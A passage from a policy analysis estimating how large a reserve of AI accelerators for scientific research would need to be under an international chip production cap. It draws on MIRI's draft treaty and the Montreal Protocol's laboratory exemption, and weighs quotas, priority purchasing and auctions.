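Actual deliveries would be much more uneven than these averages. If Solstice arrived in a single year and served only science, it alone would account for 77 percent of that year's central estimate.

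## How large a science set-aside would have to be

The central estimate of scientific need, 130,000 accelerators a year, is about 1.1 percent of the 12 million projected for 2026. A production cap would reduce the total but not the need, so science would require a larger percentage. Calculations without a named source are the author's own and use the inputs shown or estimates from earlier sections.

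### What the published proposals would limit

The closest proposal to a production cap is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips made each year. It gives no figure. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications", but prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

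The draft treaty also permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. A technical body could authorise exceptions to the treaty's limits on AI training, for example for medical technology. These provisions allow scientists to use chips but don't guarantee them any. They also don't exempt supercomputers from monitoring, which covers every cluster above 16 H100e.

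Proposals from 2026 would mostly control where chips go. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for tracking production closely so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would follow each chip from fabrication to installation and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. In the worst case, it would cap all production of new chips at zero.

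Several other proposals limit computation instead of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model. Governments would raise this ceiling in steps as AI became safer to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines computation limits with licences and chip registries. Two older plans, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), also rely on computation limits.

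Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reports that US Commerce Department officials drafted a rule requiring American permission for virtually all accelerator exports. According to Fudan University, the department withdrew the proposal before issuing it. The rule would have affected which countries got chips, but not directly how many the world made.

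No published proposal appears to say how large a reserve for science should be.

### Dividing science's share by the cap

Suppose manufacturers would make U accelerators in a year without a cap, and scientific users would take a fraction d of them. A cap allows only a fraction k of U. If science is to keep the same number of chips:

reserve as a share of capped output = (d × U) ÷ (k × U) = d ÷ k

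Uncapped output, U, cancels out, which is useful because nobody could observe it once a cap was in force. Officials would need only the number of chips reserved for science and the number allowed by the cap.

The table applies the rule to the low, central and high estimates of science's share of 2025 output (0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 percent). The second column is the cap's share of the 9.5 million accelerators sold that year.

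| Cap, as a share of uncapped output | Accelerators allowed | Reserve, low | Reserve, central | Reserve, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 25% | 2,375,000 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 950,000 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 475,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 190,000 | 25% | 50% | Not enough |
| 1% | 95,000 | 50% | 100% | Not enough |

"Not enough" means science would get fewer chips than before even if it took every one. At the high estimate of science's share, a cap at 2 percent of output would meet 80 percent of science's demand, and a cap at 1 percent would meet 40 percent.

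A science reserve would be a minor concession for other users under a loose cap, but it would become a major political fight if the cap were very tight. If all users took equal percentage cuts under a cap at half of output, non-scientific users would get 49.5 percent of uncapped output. Protecting science at the central estimate would leave them 49 percent, a loss of about 1 percent of their chips. They would lose about 9 percent under a cap at a tenth (from 9.9 to 9.0 percent of uncapped output) and about half under a cap at a fiftieth.

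Taken literally, the stated aim of MIRI's draft implies a fairly loose cap. Manufacturers will have sold roughly 32.7 million accelerators from the start of 2022 to the end of 2026 (1.0 + 2.3 + 7.9 + 9.5 + 12). Replacing a fifth of them each year would take 6.5 million chips, or 54 percent of projected 2026 output. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years. With a three-year life, replacement would take 10.9 million chips a year, or 91 percent of that output. The central estimate of science's need, 130,000 chips, would be 2.0 percent of the smaller total and 1.2 percent of the larger one, before any allowance for expansion.

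The rule would not work if production stopped, because there would be no output to divide. Laboratories would then have to get chips from existing owners. Replacing a fifth of science's 384,000 accelerators each year would take 77,000 chips, about 0.2 percent of the 32.7 million already sold. That could work for some years, although the transferred chips would be ageing too and many would be poor at double-precision arithmetic.

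A smaller reserve could be enough in two cases. Laboratories might still buy some chips on the open market, so the reserve would need to cover only the rest. Alternatively, a treaty that also banned the largest training runs could reduce commercial demand so much that factories made fewer chips than the cap allowed.

### Freezing output at an earlier year's level

A government might prefer to freeze production at the level of some past year, because that is easier to explain than a percentage of a hypothetical total. Epoch AI's trend for 2022 to 2025, 3.3-fold growth a year, gives the size of such a cut. It measures computing power, so science's share has to be in H100e too (0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 percent of 2025 output). If the cap is set at the output of n years earlier, then k is 1 ÷ 3.3ⁿ, and:

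reserve as a share of capped output = d × 3.3ⁿ

The table shows the reserve needed if the cap had applied in 2025. As a check that doesn't depend on the trend, the last column shows science's average yearly purchases of about 76,000 H100e (96,000 accelerators × 0.79) divided by estimated sales in each year.

| Output frozen at the level of | Cap as a share of 2025 output | Reserve, low | Reserve, central | Reserve, high | Central, from sales estimates |
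|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 30% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 9% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 15% | 5.8% |
| 2022 | 3% | 11% | 22% | 50% | 25% |
| 2021 | 0.8% | 36% | 71% | Not enough | No data |

The two methods agree fairly well. The trend overstates the reserve for a 2024 freeze because output grew only 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, and the sales totals for 2022 and 2023 omit several chipmakers. Moving the base year back by one year roughly triples the reserve, so the choice of base year affects the result more than most of the uncertainty about science's share.

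After the freeze, the growth that commercial output would have had no longer matters. The cap stays constant, so the reserve changes only with scientific demand:

reserve after t years = starting reserve × (yearly growth factor of scientific demand)ᵗ

The next table applies the two growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found for public machines, 1.8-fold a year in computing power and about 11 percent a year in chips per leading machine. The slower rate would be more realistic under MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict the design of better AI chips, so laboratories could expand only by adding chips.

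| Level of the freeze | Growth in scientific demand | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 output | 11% a year | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 2025 output | 1.8-fold a year | 0.6% | 11% | Not enough |
| 2023 output | 11% a year | 6.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 2023 output | 1.8-fold a year | 6.5% | Not enough | Not enough |

Under a long freeze, a government could not promise that science's computing power would keep growing at its past rate. Even if the cap were set at 2025 output, scientific demand growing 1.8-fold a year would equal all of that output in under nine years.

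### How the Montreal Protocol exempted laboratories

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that phased out production of a useful class of goods while protecting research. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. It still allows the production needed for uses that member countries agree are essential.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021) sets out the two-part test. A use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no feasible and acceptable alternative. Member countries created a temporary exemption for laboratory and analytical uses, extended it several times, and made it indefinite in 2019.

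Laboratories use tiny amounts of the substances the treaty controls. In 2025 the treaty barred Japan from producing or consuming carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, except for exempt uses. Japanese laboratories used 7.9 ODP-tonnes of it. An ODP-tonne weights each tonne by how much ozone the substance can destroy. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists Japan's baseline, the historical level against which the treaty measures cuts, as 19,602 ODP-tonnes for production and 74,879 for consumption. Laboratory use was therefore 0.04 percent of the production baseline and 0.01 percent of the consumption baseline. Worldwide, laboratories consumed a total of 100 tonnes of controlled substances in 2024, down from 349 in 2010.

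American laboratories' use fell even faster, from a peak of 55 ODP-tonnes in 2004 to 4.2 in 2019. The EPA attributes the decline to laboratories switching to other chemicals even though the exemption was available. Some laboratories still need the old chemicals because official testing standards specify them.

Several safeguards stop factories from using the laboratory exemption as a loophole. Suppliers must sell the chemicals at high purity, in cylinders of at most three litres or glass ampoules of at most 10 millilitres. EPA's *Exemption for Laboratory and Analytical Uses* requires American distributors to report quarterly how much of each substance they receive from each producer or importer. Governments have also narrowed the list of eligible uses. From 2002, according to FindLaw, it excluded uses such as forensic fingerprinting and testing for tar in road-paving materials.

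The treaty also excludes feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, from its count of production, and this exclusion is far larger. Companies made 595,970 tonnes of phased-out substances in 2024, and 93 percent served as feedstock. Feedstock use of all controlled substances doubled between 2010 and 2024, from 1.06 million to 2.16 million tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This shows how large an exclusion can become if it has no ceiling, though it is not evidence of cheating, because feedstock is supposed to be used up in manufacturing.

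The precedent is weaker for accelerators in at least four ways:

- Science takes about 1 percent of accelerators, 25 times the laboratory share of Japan's production baseline. With a share of 0.04 percent, even a cap at a hundredth of output would require a reserve of only 4 percent.
- A laboratory uses up a solvent, while an accelerator runs for years and can switch to another job overnight.
- Small containers make it impractical to supply a factory with laboratory chemicals. No packaging can make a supercomputer useful for research but useless for AI training.
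- Laboratories have been replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas their demand for computing keeps growing.

Many laboratories might also fail the second half of the essential-use test. LineShine and Fugaku run large simulations on ordinary processors, so a strict official could argue that these laboratories have an alternative to accelerators.

### Designing the reserve

The Montreal Protocol reduces most permitted production to zero, so its laboratory exemption has to be outside the limit. Under a chip production cap above zero, governments can either reserve part of the capped output for science or let manufacturers make scientific chips in addition to it. At the central estimate of 95,000 scientific accelerators, extra production would raise a cap of 950,000 to 1,045,000 and would double a cap of 95,000. If the cap is set at the number of chips that governments judge the world can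 safely add, scientific chips should count towards it.

A fixed number of chips would protect science better than a fixed percentage. Suppose a government reserves 2 percent of the chips allowed under a cap at half of output, and later tightens the cap to a tenth. The reserve would fall from 95,000 accelerators to 19,000, although scientific need had not changed. Relaxing the cap in steps, as Finke proposes for training limits, would cause the reverse problem. A 10 percent reserve would grow from 95,000 chips under a cap at a tenth to 475,000 under a cap at half. A fixed number could also become outdated, so I would set one for five years and then review it against laboratories' records.

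The unit used to measure the reserve affects which chips laboratories choose. Scientific users' recent purchases average 0.79 H100e per accelerator, so 95,000 accelerators amount to 75,000 H100e. If the reserve were set at 95,000 chips, laboratories could get 240,000 H100e by buying only Nvidia B300s. If it were set at 75,000 H100e, they could buy about 30,000 B300s or 76,000 of AMD's MI300As, which would encourage them to choose chips that are good at simulation and comparatively weak at AI.

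Measuring the set-aside in FP64 speed would create a loophole. One H200 has the FP64 speed of more than 30 B300s, so an allowance for a single H200 would let a laboratory buy B300s with the AI computing power of at least 76 H100s (30 × 2.53). Requiring a minimum FP64 speed for some of the reserved chips would be safer. If the 57 percent in Snell's survey is a fair guide, about 54,000 of the 95,000 should meet that minimum. Regulators would have to order those chips in advance, because manufacturers with limited packaging capacity might otherwise make only chips designed for AI.

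Laboratories also need to save allowances, since they buy flagship machines years apart. JUPITER has 8.5 percent of the scientific accelerators in the machine count. A country with 8.5 percent of a 95,000-chip reserve would get about 8,000 a year, so it would need almost three years' allowance to build a machine of JUPITER's size. It should be able to save the allowance without storing the chips. Manufacturers could sell this year's unused chips to someone else and supply the laboratory from a later year's output.

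There has to be a limit on how much of this saved allowance countries can use at once. If they all saved five years' worth and used it at the same time, they would take 475,000 accelerators, half of a cap set at a tenth of output. The Montreal Protocol is a modest precedent for accounting across years. The Ozone Secretariat records countries that exceed a year's limit because they have stored chemicals for later destruction or permitted use, and lists five such cases for 2024.

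Dividing the reserve between countries would probably be harder than setting its size. US national and weapons laboratories have about 60 percent of the accelerators counted. Four EU machines (JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5) have 19 percent, and China has none in the count. China would have a veto under MIRI's draft and would be unlikely to accept an allocation of zero. Past purchases are also a poor guide to what poorer countries need. One compromise would be to allocate two-thirds of the reserve according to existing machines and put the rest in a common pool, to which researchers from any country could apply. With a reserve of 95,000 accelerators a year, the pool would get about 32,000, more than JUPITER contains.

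The choice of who is eligible has a smaller effect on the total. With a cap at a tenth of output, the central reserve is about 7 percent for open civilian research, 10 percent under the middle definition and 11 percent if it includes companies' technical computing (scaled by their shares of chips for 2023 to 2025). The middle definition, with a separate account for weapons laboratories, still seems best.

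The approval process could combine two methods from the Montreal Protocol. A standing permission, like the protocol's laboratory exemption, would suit university clusters with a few dozen accelerators. Critical uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, need individual approval and an accounting report. Canada had the only such exemption for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes. Supercomputers with thousands of accelerators should be reviewed at least as closely.

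### Objections to a reserve

Scientific supercomputers are powerful enough to train the models that a cap might be meant to prevent. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take 16 H100s two years, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent efficiency. On the same assumptions, JUPITER's 23,536 GH200s could finish it in about 12 hours. Even a reserve of 1 or 2 percent could therefore be used for banned training runs.

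That is a good reason to monitor scientific machines, but it hardly justifies denying them chips, since regulators could guarantee laboratories a supply and still inspect what they ran. One drawback of monitoring is that runs above 10²² operations would need advance approval, and these would probably include some weather models. At the H100 speed assumed above, 10²² operations take 117 GPU-days. AIFS took 448 GPU-days to train, so it would cross the threshold if its GPUs ran at more than about a quarter of that speed.

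Some controls would also hinder simulations. MIRI's draft would let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, because training currently needs faster connections than answering users' requests. A molecular simulation on one GPU might be unaffected, but the JUPITER climate model must exchange data between thousands of chips. Limits on numerical precision, which the draft also allows, would harm simulations less. Inspectors could disable a chip's 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and leave FP64 available, although the chip would then be much less useful for scientific AI.

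Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel commercial work as science. Suppose, using invented prices, that a cap raises the market price of an accelerator from $30,000 to $90,000 but laboratories still pay the old price. Each reserved chip would then be worth $60,000 more outside the reserve, and all 95,000 reserved chips together $5.7 billion more. Without forging any documents, a company could profit by paying for a laboratory's building and taking half of the computing time in return, much as AMD does with Lux.

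Counting only time spent on eligible research against the reserve would remove part of that incentive. The company's half of the machine would have to come from the commercial part of the cap. Accelerators are also easier to track than chemicals because they have serial numbers and stay in one place. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval for any transfer of AI chips, which would make it hard to resell reserved ones secretly. False descriptions of what a machine is running would be harder to detect, even with access to job records.

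Priority purchasing is a simpler alternative to a fixed quota. A laboratory would go to the front of the queue but pay the market price. The US Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill contained a similar rule, the GAIN AI Act, to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a right of first refusal that chipmakers would have to honour before exporting. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warns that the bill's definition of a backlog is ambiguous because it depends on what counts as a standard delivery time.

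Priority would help with the problem Lockwood describes, in which hyperscalers get the newest chips first, but it would do little for a university that could not afford them. Under a loose cap, prices might rise only slightly, so I would try priority before a quota. Under a tight cap, prices could rise so much that priority would be worthless to anyone on a public budget.

Larger budgets would solve that problem directly. A government could auction permits to buy accelerators and give scientists part of the proceeds. In the invented example, with a cap of 950,000 chips and permits worth $60,000 each, the auction would raise $57 billion. Permits for 95,000 scientific chips would cost $5.7 billion, or 10 percent of the revenue, the same fraction as the reserve. A laboratory could also spend the cash on something more useful, such as programmers or ordinary processors.

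The case for a quota is that legislatures can cut a budget every year. Congress's refusal to fund the full White House request for AI and quantum research suggests this risk is real. The auction proceeds might go to science at first and to something else after an election. A reserve written into a treaty would be harder to take away, though laboratories would still need enough money to buy the chips.

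Even a generous reserve would not protect science from higher costs, because it guarantees only a quantity of chips, and chipmakers with less to sell would probably charge more for them. Governments could require chipmakers to supply laboratories at the old price. If chipmakers recovered the lost $60,000 per reserved chip from their other customers, those customers would pay about $6,700 more per chip under a cap at a tenth of output (60,000 × 10 ÷ 90). Hyperscalers may be able to tolerate that, but price control would also make scientific orders the least attractive to fill.

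A cap could also leave too few orders to justify designing another specialised chip like AMD's MI300A, particularly if the manufacturer could use the same packaging capacity for a more profitable AI chip. El Capitan alone took roughly 40 percent of estimated MI300A sales in 2024. Researchers who rent chips would also face higher cloud prices unless the reserve covered their hours. Governments would therefore need to fund scientific computing and commission suitable chips as well as reserve a share of output.
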